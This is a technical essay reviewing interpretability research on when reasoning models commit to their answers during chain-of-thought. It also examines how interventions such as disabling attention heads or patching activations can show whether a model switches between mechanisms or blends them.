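The study kept only texts where the model's answer without reasoning was wrong and its confidence rose by at least 0.5. It also dropped texts in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both may begin with "4". For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the paper lists 7,883 texts in its count of these collisions, so the 3,119 behind the ratio are at most 40 per cent of the total.

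The 0.5 threshold doesn't inflate the ratio for a gradual climb, because dividing a rise of 0.5 at random among 20 sentences gives the same typical ratio as dividing a rise of 0.9. The filters do change the kind of text that the finding describes. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the filters favour problems on which the reasoning helps, and they don't analyse the excluded texts separately.

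Many of those texts probably had no transition to find. Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence without requiring the model to be wrong at first, and in many of their texts the answer never changed. These are their figures for Qwen3-4B, after they filtered out changes that lasted fewer than three sentences:

| Task | Texts in which the answer never changes | Average number of changes per text |
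|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 0.61 |
| Problems with numerical answers | 23.5% | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 0.02 |

If a model would pick the same tool before and after its reasoning, it doesn't settle on a tool during the text, either abruptly or gradually. Including such texts in an average curve would raise the curve's starting level without affecting its slope.

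Other texts settle more than once. Scalena and colleagues counted the confident guesses that gpt-oss-20b later dropped in each text. On MATH-500, 59 per cent of 4,366 texts had none, 26 per cent had one and 15 per cent had two or more. Texts with more dropped guesses were longer, with median lengths of 428, 609 and 904 tokens for the three groups. Different texts on the same problem often passed through the same wrong answers.

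On ZebraLogic, 166 of the 187 texts in the comparison contained at least two confident wrong guesses, so a single commitment boundary describes these texts poorly. The model may change its answer abruptly several times, but the study doesn't measure how sharp each change is. If the model switched its answer from 85 to 95 and was equally confident in both, $p_i$ would hardly change under the main definition.

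### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the reasoning after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 texts by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they cut the text at the boundary and changed a fraction of the numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the full text and changed numbers only after the boundary. The model's original answer survived in the following percentages of runs:

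| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Without any changes, the text up to the boundary always led to the original answer.

The comparison is unbalanced because the model can still read the intact earlier reasoning when the changes come after the boundary, but has nothing else to rely on when they come before it. A fairer test would also change the early numbers while keeping the later text, which may repeat the correct intermediate results.

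The text after the boundary can also affect the answer. When half of its numbers were changed and everything up to the boundary was left intact, the model gave a different answer in 28 per cent of runs. Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after the boundary as having little or no influence on the answer. That fits what happens when the text is left alone, but the changed answers show that the model still uses it.

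The experiment also can't distinguish an abrupt commitment from a gradual one. Changing numbers in the first half of the text would also do more damage if confidence climbed steadily through that half and then levelled off.

### The top answer can only change abruptly

Datta and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, apparently on the same 500 mathematics problems, and their result looks quite different. With the model's reasoning effort set to medium, as in the study by Scalena and colleagues, the forced answer changed 13.8 times per text on average, and still changed 2.7 times after filtering.

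Both results can be right, because one study recorded which answer was most probable and the other recorded how probable it was. Early in a text, the most probable answer might be 80 with a probability of 0.12, then 15 with 0.10, then 36 with 0.14. The answer has changed twice, but its probability has changed little. The two studies also selected different texts, and Datta and colleagues looked only at the most probable first token.

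A record of top answers can't show whether a change was gradual. If the probability of the answer 95 climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over 100 sentences and the only alternative is 85, the top answer still changes in a single sentence. Datta and colleagues therefore have evidence of how many times the answer changes in a single text and when, but not of how sharp the changes are.

They conclude that models write about half of their reasoning tokens after the last change. The simple average over the 24 combinations of model and task is 42 per cent before filtering, with values ranging from 16 to 65 per cent, and 43 per cent after filtering. On three harder collections, including AIME 2026, the figure was between 32 and 67 per cent. These are all averages over many texts, and a typical text may look different.

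*Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Boppana, Ma and colleagues, also finds that models settle early. As Scalena and colleagues describe it, the study measures how accurately a monitor that reads only the text predicts the final answer partway through the reasoning, and compares this with the accuracy of either a probe on the activations or a forced answer. The probe can identify the answer before the text mentions it, and the gap between the methods depends on the difficulty of the question. Because accuracy is an average over questions, this gap shows that information is available early but not how quickly it appears in any one text.

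### Forced answers can miss an available answer

A sudden rise in forced-answer confidence may come long after the outcome is practically certain. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut reasoning texts at every tenth of their length, then forced one answer and sampled eight free continuations at each cut. For GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, after 10 per cent of the text, the continuations recovered the correct answer for 92 per cent of problems, while forced answers were correct for 22 per cent.

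The errors suggest that the forced answer often comes from an unfinished calculation. One problem defines $f(x) = 2^x$ and asks for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, which is 256. When forced to answer after a tenth of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave 4, the value after two of the four applications of $f$. All eight continuations reached 256. In another case, the forced answer to an alternating sum was 50 instead of −50, and this error persisted through 80 per cent of the text.

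Wang and Zhu tried five phrases for forcing an answer with each of three models on 100 problems, and the forced answers still trailed the continuations by 39 to 94 percentage points. The gap shrinks later in the text. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 54 points after a tenth of the reasoning to 9 points at the midpoint.

The continuations may succeed so often because the model can solve the problem from almost anywhere, rather than because it has committed to an answer after a tenth of its text. Wang and Zhu had Qwen3-32B attempt each problem eight times from scratch and took the most common answer, which was correct for 87.6 per cent of the problems it could solve. Continuing from the first tenth gave 89.0 per cent. In a smaller test, they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in this first tenth with random ones, which lowered the rate of correct continuations by only 2.8 points. They conclude that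 the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model that can solve the problem again would also pass this test.

Dalton found an even clearer case of misleading forced answers in addition problems. Two versions of Olmo-3 answered 100 problems with two- and four-digit numbers and got 99 and 98 per cent right without any reasoning. When Dalton supplied the first two thirds of a written solution and then forced an answer, at most 22 per cent of the answers were correct. After the complete reasoning, 89 to 96 per cent were correct.

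Someone who measured only the last third of these texts would see a large rise and might wrongly conclude that the model committed to its answer there. The study by Scalena and colleagues would exclude most such texts, because the model gets the answer right without reasoning. But in the texts they kept, the model may also have been able to reach the answer in some way that forcing an answer interrupts.

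Dalton's accuracy curves, which dip in the middle of the reasoning, are averages over texts. Dalton also located the point in each text after which the answer stays correct, and found that it comes late. But the location of that point doesn't show whether the recovery in a single text takes one step or several.

### An average that should have stayed flat

Wang and Zhu also plotted the average rate of correct continuations against the position of the cut. On MATH-500, the average rises at first and then falls. Between the midpoint and nine tenths of the way through the text, it drops from 81.0 to 67.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and from 91.0 to 79.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B's average rises from 71.2 to 80.6 per cent.

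They attribute the fall to later tokens that disturb an answer the model had already reached. They found this in individual texts from the smaller Qwen3-8B. On 29 problems, early stopping gave the right answer, but in the full text the model reached that answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

As a general explanation for the average, though, it conflicts with the law of total probability. If the continuations come from the same distribution as the original texts, the average at every cut should equal the accuracy of the full texts. Qwen3-32B's full texts were correct 82 per cent of the time, which agrees with the 81.0 per cent at the midpoint, but the 67.5 per cent near the end is too low. The rise and fall of the average suggests that the continuations differ from the original texts.

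A limit on length is one possible cause. In at least one experiment, Wang and Zhu allowed each continuation twice as many tokens as the original text had left. A continuation from the first tenth could be up to 1.8 times as long as the whole text, but one from the last tenth only 0.2 times as long. If the same limit applied here, continuations that started another check near the end would often run out of tokens before giving an answer, and so count as wrong.

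Wang and Zhu also report how much the success rate varied within single texts. Among problems that the model could solve and where at least six of eight continuations were correct at some cut, the highest and lowest rates in a text differed by 0.46 on average. Much of that difference could be sampling noise, because each rate is estimated from only eight continuations. A text with a constant success rate of 0.86 would show a difference of about 0.33 over nine cuts from sampling alone. The cuts are also far apart (290 tokens in a text of 2,900), so a one-token jump and a climb over 200 tokens can look identical.

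### Log-odds before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues used exact log-odds, the readout best suited to measuring how sharp a change is, because they have no sampling noise and don't level off as probabilities do. Qwen3-4B had to write five lines, ending with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers is even. One variation reworded the prompt, and another replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". In a fourth task, the model compared two sums.

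In the basic version, the verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, and the log-odds had settled on it 17 tokens earlier. The averages for the two variations were 20 and 17 tokens. For the comparison of sums, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the log-odds settled 31 tokens before it, so they typically favored the eventual answer almost from the start. In eight of these texts, the log-odds settled on a wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before the model stated it.

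Zhang and colleagues dated each text separately, which avoids the blurring caused by averaging curves, but their main results are average dates. An average lead of 17 tokens could come from log-odds that jump from −5 to +5 in one token or from log-odds that rise gradually over 25 tokens. They report that a higher required margin delays the date, so at least some texts must take several tokens to reach the higher margins.

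The tasks are also much simpler than competition mathematics. Once the model has written the sum of the four numbers, whether that sum is even follows immediately. The log-odds may settle quickly because the answer follows so directly from the sum the model has just written, and the rigid format leaves little room to revise it.

### Critical windows

The outcome of a generated text can become fixed within a few tokens even if the network computes in the same way throughout. The theory of critical windows explains why. A critical window is a narrow interval of generation during which some feature of the final output is determined. Researchers first developed the theory for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and later extended it to language models.

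Suppose a model's additions end in either 95 or 85. We can sort all the texts it might write into two groups by their final answer and ask how strongly each token points to one group. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{P(95 \mid x_{1:t})}{P(85 \mid x_{1:t})} = \ln\frac{P(95)}{P(85)} + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ln\frac{p(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1},\, 95)}{p(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1},\, 85)} .$$

Here $p(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1}, 95)$ is the probability of token $x_s$ among the texts that begin with $x_{1:s-1}$ and end in 95. A token that is equally common before 95 and before other answers adds nothing to the sum. "The tens make 80" probably appears about as often before a wrong answer as before a correct one, so it barely changes the probability of 95. "Carry the 1" is much more common before 95. If it is 100 times as common, it adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which raises the probability of 95 from 0.1 to about 0.9.

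The width of the window depends on how quickly the two groups diverge. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 4.4 units of log-odds, which is two or three tokens if each adds 2 units and about 88 tokens if each adds 0.05. The theory therefore predicts narrow windows only where the continuations that lead to different answers soon look different.

The window usually describes the groups as a whole. Let $d(t)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of openings of length $t$. When $d(t)$ is near 0, the first $t$ tokens give almost no information about the answer. When it is near 1, they determine the answer in almost every text. The window is the interval of $t$ between these two extremes.

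Like an average curve, this description can make abrupt commitments look gradual. If every text commits in a single token, but that token is equally likely to be any of the first 100, then $d(t) = t/100$ and the window for the group covers all 100 tokens. Only a narrow window for the group gives information about how quickly single texts commit.

### One sampled word can fix the answer

The most abrupt change comes from the random choice of a token. Suppose the model has written "So the sum is" and gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "85" a probability of 0.1. Both probabilities come from the same run of the network and the same components. A sampling procedure outside the network then picks one of the two. If the model never revises its answer, the probability that the final answer is 95 goes from 0.9 to either 1 or 0 in one token.

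A forced answer will also jump, because the model can now read the number in its own text. The continuations jumped like this after GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". In the addition, the model may start copying the number at this point or keep calculating, and the jump would look the same either way.

Dalton's addition problems show how strongly written text can influence a model's answer. On ten problems, one version of Olmo-3 had reasoned its way to a wrong sum, although it gave the correct one when asked directly. When Dalton gave it the faulty reasoning again, it repeated the wrong sum all ten times. Another version, which could also give the correct sums, repeated the error on seven.

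Always choosing the most probable token, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes the random choice, but a number that the model writes with certainty still affects everything after it. Scalena and colleagues don't report how often the commitment boundary in their texts falls on the first sentence that states the final answer. If it usually does, the sharp rise in confidence may mostly reflect the answer's appearance in the text, and the process that produced the answer could have been gradual.

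## How can interventions show whether the mechanism itself switched or blended?

Researchers can disable mechanisms within a single generation to find out which components produced the answer before and after a sharp rise in confidence. The rise alone doesn't show this. In the addition example, they would estimate the generation's switch time, cut the text ten steps before it, and force an answer three times: once with the addition components (mechanism A) disabled, once with the repetition components (mechanism B) disabled, and once with both disabled. They would repeat this ten steps after the switch.

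Interventions don't always require knowing which components carry out a mechanism. *Thought Anchors* uses one that stops all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. Applying it to "So the sum is 95" would prevent the model from copying 95 from that sentence, even if we didn't know which attention heads do the copying. It would also disrupt addition if the sentence contained partial results, but this one doesn't.

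The text has to stay fixed. If the researchers also disabled components while the model was writing, it would write something else and might switch at a different step. But disabling the addition components only at the forced answer may not be enough, because the network may have computed 95 at an earlier position and kept it in its activations there. If the answer doesn't change, the researchers should run the same text again with those components disabled at the earlier positions too.

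### Predictions for a single generation

A convenient measure is the log-odds of the answer that the intact model prefers at that step, against its strongest rival. Suppose these log-odds are 5 in the intact model and 0 with both mechanisms disabled, and that the two contributions add up. The table shows how much the log-odds would fall:

| What happens in the generation | A disabled before | B disabled before | A disabled after | B disabled after |
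|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp switch from A to B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Steady, even blend | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow shift from A to B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Addition throughout, but a new preferred answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Each mechanism fully replaces the other if needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the forced answer might jump from 85 to 95 at the supposed switch, even though addition produces both answers. The last row shows why it helps to disable both mechanisms together. Doing so causes a drop of 5 in every row, which distinguishes two mechanisms that can replace each other from components that play no role.

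These log-odds have no sampling noise, so a test at two steps requires only eight forced answers per generation, two of them with the network intact.

### Averaging the effects at fixed steps

Of the 100 generations that switch sharply at steps 1 to 100, 60 are still adding at step 40. Disabling addition at that step has an effect of 5 in each of those 60 and no effect in the other 40, so the average effect is 3. Disabling repetition at the same step has an average effect of 2. At step 60, the average effect is 2 for disabling addition and 3 for disabling repetition.

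These averages are the same as those for the slow shift in the table, so they make it look as if both mechanisms matter on both sides, even though no generation used both at once. If the switches are sharp, the individual effects are all 0 or 5, whereas in a slow shift every generation loses 3 from one intervention and 2 from the other.

Aligning generations by their own switch times before averaging preserves the sharp switch, but only if those times are estimated correctly. If 20 of the 100 estimates are so late that even the test before the estimated switch comes after the actual one, the average effects in that test are 4 for addition and 1 for repetition. This again looks like a partial blend, even though each individual effect is still 0 or 5.

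### A different answer for each mechanism

Researchers can arrange for each mechanism to produce a different answer, rather than remove any of them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses this approach to study how language models look up which things in a text belong together.

One of their prompts says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. They chose a layer where this state already specifies what to look up, but the network hasn't yet retrieved the answer. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state specifies:

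| Mechanism | What the state specifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself | pie |
| None of these (the swap has no effect) | – | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms determined more of the answers there, and many of the remaining answers were close to the position that the copied state specified. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this pattern on two tasks, and two of the nine showed it on all ten tasks.

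Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula that combines the three mechanisms. It gives each item $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_R\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the list positions the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the other two terms each raise the score of a single item. The weights come from the data.

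The paper reports 95 per cent agreement with the language model, measured as the similarity between probability distributions, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On the same scale, giving every item equal probability scores 50 per cent, and a model based on the older view that only the exact position matters scores 44 per cent.

### Does the mixing happen within each prompt?

*Mixing Mechanisms* concludes that models use the three mechanisms simultaneously, but shows the mixing only in pooled counts and averages. The counts record one answer per swap, so they can't show how close the other answers came. The paper also fits the formula to averages, each taken over 150 swaps with the same three positions.

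The model might give "ale" and "pie" a probability of 0.5 each in every swap, or it might give "ale" a probability of 1 in half of the swaps and "pie" a probability of 1 in the other half. The formula fits both cases equally well. Weakening the lexical mechanism would shift the answer probabilities in every prompt in the first case, but in only half of the prompts in the second.

Indirect evidence makes mixing within prompts seem more likely than a single mechanism per prompt. In the average scores, the lexical mechanism's peak grows and the positional mechanism's peak shrinks when their targets are close together. If each prompt used a single mechanism, the distance between the targets would have to influence which mechanism it used. Also, when Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the item to which the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed, the model fell back on position, so the positional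 information was already available. A histogram of the log-odds of "ale" against "pie" in single prompts would test for mixing directly, since it should have two distant peaks if each prompt uses a single mechanism.

All of this concerns a single prediction, so to follow a generation, a researcher would have to repeat such a test at successive steps. In the addition example, they could change 36 to 46 in the question and change the written sum to 85, but leave "The tens make 80" and "The units make 15" as they are. An answer of 105 then suggests that the model is adding the numbers in the question, 95 that it is adding the partial results, and 85 that it is repeating the written sum.

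### When does a combined effect show a blend?

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) asks whether reasoning models derive their answers by reasoning, by recalling them from memory, or both. One intervention adds a misleading cue to the reasoning, and another plants a false answer in the model's memory. Each changed some final answers. When both pointed to the same wrong answer, they succeeded more often than either did alone. The paper takes this as support for the view that reasoning and recall operate at the same time.

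But the success rate can rise even if no run combines the two. If the cue alone changes the answer on 30 per cent of questions and the false memory alone changes it on a different 20 per cent, using both will change 50 per cent, with each run relying on only one. A rate above the sum would be better evidence of combination, because some answers would then have changed only when both were used. The same comparison would help with *Mixing Mechanisms*, where models consistently chose an item when two mechanisms pointed to it.

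### Circuits that merge mechanisms

The usual way of finding a circuit can also combine mechanisms that no single example uses together. It scores how much each connection in the network contributes to the answer in every example, averages these scores over the data set, and keeps the highest-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the data set deliberately mixes an addition task with entity binding, the kind of lookup that *Mixing Mechanisms* studies.

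They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the correct answer and 0 if it does no better than a network with the whole circuit disabled. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
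| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed data gave one circuit that works for both tasks. Its connections show that it contains two mechanisms, although nothing in its scores suggests this. Of these connections, 15 per cent are shared only with the addition circuit, 55 per cent only with the entity-binding circuit and 28 per cent with both.

Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. Among 136 pairs, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Those seven pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms within one task, because a one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other. The study showed merging only across different tasks, but averaging works the same way within a task.

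Some of the differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for looking up the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions moved apart, so no obvious point separates one mechanism from the next.

Rai and colleagues address this by grouping examples by their individual scores before averaging. In all seven pairs without transfer, this largely separated the two variants. In the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. A researcher could group the steps of a single generation the same way, but would need a similar comparison with random groups, because a clustering algorithm will divide even a gradual change into groups.

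### Copying that starts after two repetitions

The repetition study by Mahaut and Franzon comes closer to showing a change of mechanism within a text. The two heads whose contributions rose at the second repetition also contributed when the prompt already contained the phrase twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts some other way and that the repeated text then activates copying.

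They plotted the contributions against the number of repetitions, which is determined by the text, so the rise can't come from choosing the step with the largest change. But the curves average many texts and have only one point per repetition, typically about every 25 tokens. Another head continued to support the loop after the copying heads had become active, which looks more like an added mechanism than a replacement.

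They also varied how the model chose its tokens. With more random sampling, loops from constructed prompts usually kept their wording, while natural loops often continued with different wording. This supports there being two mechanisms but doesn't show where the model switches between them. To find that point, researchers could disable the two copying heads in individual texts, both before and after the second repetition. If copying takes over there, disabling the heads should break the loop only after the second repetition.

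### Backup components

Disabling a mechanism can have little effect because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in models recalling facts, where disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Other components compensated for many heads in the later layers, but disabling those heads still had a small, noticeable effect.

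If addition contributes 5 to the log-odds and a backup restores 4 of that, disabling addition lowers the log-odds by only 1. Comparing the two mechanisms still helps here, because disabling repetition has no effect. But if addition has a strong backup and repetition has none, then in an even blend, disabling addition would lower the log-odds by 0.5 and disabling repetition would lower them by 2.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that repetition dominates.

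In the addition example, the backup may be the other mechanism, copying. Once the text contains 95, a model that is still adding could copy that number as soon as the researcher disables addition. The answer would stay 95, hiding the role of addition. If the researcher changes the written sum to 85, the intact model would answer 95 and the model without addition would answer 85, revealing the backup. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the original component or the one that compensates for it is responsible for the output. For the mechanism share, the original component is responsible, because the share describes the intact network.

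### Activations that never occur naturally

Setting a component's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the disabled mechanism. If this general damage adds 1 unit to each effect, the four effects for a sharp switch become 6, 1, 1 and 6. A researcher could mistake the two small effects for a minor contribution from the other mechanism.

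Researchers can estimate the damage by disabling the same number of randomly chosen components at the same steps. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related control. The procedure sets activations to zero in the reasoning steps with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how strongly the answer depends on each step, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from interventions at matched positions in the same text. It uses the attribution scores only to help choose the steps, not as causal evidence.

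Replacing activations with those from another natural prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, usually disrupts the model less than setting them to zero. But activations from two natural prompts can still form an unnatural combination, so this method needs the random control too.

### Effects squeezed by saturation

Measuring the effects in probabilities can make a blend look like a sharp switch. Suppose addition adds 7 to the log-odds of the correct answer and repetition adds 3, while everything else in the network lowers them by 4:

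| Components disabled | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Addition | −1 | 0.27 |
| Repetition | 3 | 0.95 |

Disabling addition lowers the probability by 0.73, and disabling repetition lowers it by 0.045. These figures suggest that addition provides 94 per cent of the combined contribution, when it actually provides 70 per cent. If the proportions later reverse, a slow shift from 70 to 30 per cent addition will look like an almost complete switch to repetition. Recording only whether the answer changes exaggerates the shift even more, because at first the answer would change only when addition is disabled, and later only when repetition is disabled.

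Both effects can vanish if the model is more certain. Suppose an even blend of the two mechanisms produces log-odds of 12, with no opposing influence. Removing either mechanism still leaves log-odds of 6, so the probability stays above 0.99.

The log-odds avoid this problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) use a similar measure, the difference between the raw scores of the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. They also measure how far the whole output distribution moves, which can reveal effects that don't involve those two tokens.

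### Dating and testing on different data

The before-and-after test is circular if the researcher dates the switch by the largest change in the effects, because noise can create a false switch, as it does in an aligned average. Suppose the mechanisms stay evenly blended over 50 steps, and the effect of disabling addition varies randomly around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The largest drop between neighbouring steps would still average about 3 units.

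Splitting the answers doesn't help, because the effects themselves fluctuate. A better approach is to date the switch with one readout and test it with another, for instance by dating it from answers to the altered text and testing it by disabling components. Testing several steps away from the estimated date also helps. Ten steps before and after that date, the effect in the steady blend averages 2.5 again, while with a real, permanent switch the effect is still 5 on one side and 0 on the other. The researcher should also choose which components to disable using other generations, since picking those with the largest change would likewise favor chance fluctuations.

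### Following components from token to token

No published study seems to apply the before-and-after test to two rival mechanisms in single generations, though a few studies follow parts of the network through a text.

Dura and colleagues took the outputs of attention heads at every token of a written solution and inserted them into a run where Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, answered directly. Because the effects of single tokens were noisy, the researchers pooled them by part of speech, which discards the order of the steps. They also always inserted the outputs at the position of the final answer, so the experiment shows where useful information arises but not which mechanism would produce an answer at each step. Inserting one head's output at a time had no meaningful effect, but inserting those of a selected set together did. Disabling heads one at a time could likewise miss an active mechanism.

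Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, calculate something that resembles a mechanism share at every token. They learn one direction in the hidden activations for knowledge stored in the model and another for information from the prompt. If $p_i$ and $c_i$ are the absolute sizes of the activations at token $i$ along these directions, the score for the prompt is

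$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i + p_i}.$$

They found that models drew on both the prompt and stored knowledge while writing an explanation, slightly favouring stored knowledge. When the two conflicted, the activations moved towards the prompt's direction near the final answer.

However, an intermediate score is weak evidence of a blend. Activations are rarely exactly zero along any direction, so a model that uses only the prompt might have $c_i = 3$ and $p_i = 1$, giving a score of 0.75. A complete switch would then move the score from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1. The score also measures how strongly the activations point in a direction, which doesn't show how much the output depends on them. Islam and colleagues did intervene along the two directions, and report that changing the stored-knowledge direction reduced hallucinations.

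Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a step-by-step test in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. They asked models to find a random code in a long document and copy it. At each token, they ran the network once and identified the heads that attended most strongly to the token being copied. Then they discarded the output, disabled those heads and generated the token again. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of random heads or heads that retrieve information most often on average.

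They also found backup heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which began to attend to the code as they disabled more of the active heads. Accuracy still fell from 1 to 0 by the time they had disabled 20 active heads.

The active heads changed quickly. Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 at a time, and 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at some point. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring tokens, about 28 per cent were active at both. The model therefore switches at almost every token if each set of heads counts as a separate mechanism, but not at all if copying counts as one mechanism.

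In the addition example, a fixed list of repetition heads may therefore be unreliable. It might include the heads that copy most often on average but miss some that copy at the tested step. Disabling the listed heads would then weaken the answer without changing it, so a generation that relied entirely on repetition would look like a blend. Lin and colleagues avoid this by identifying the heads again at every token, and a before-and-after test could do the same for both mechanisms.
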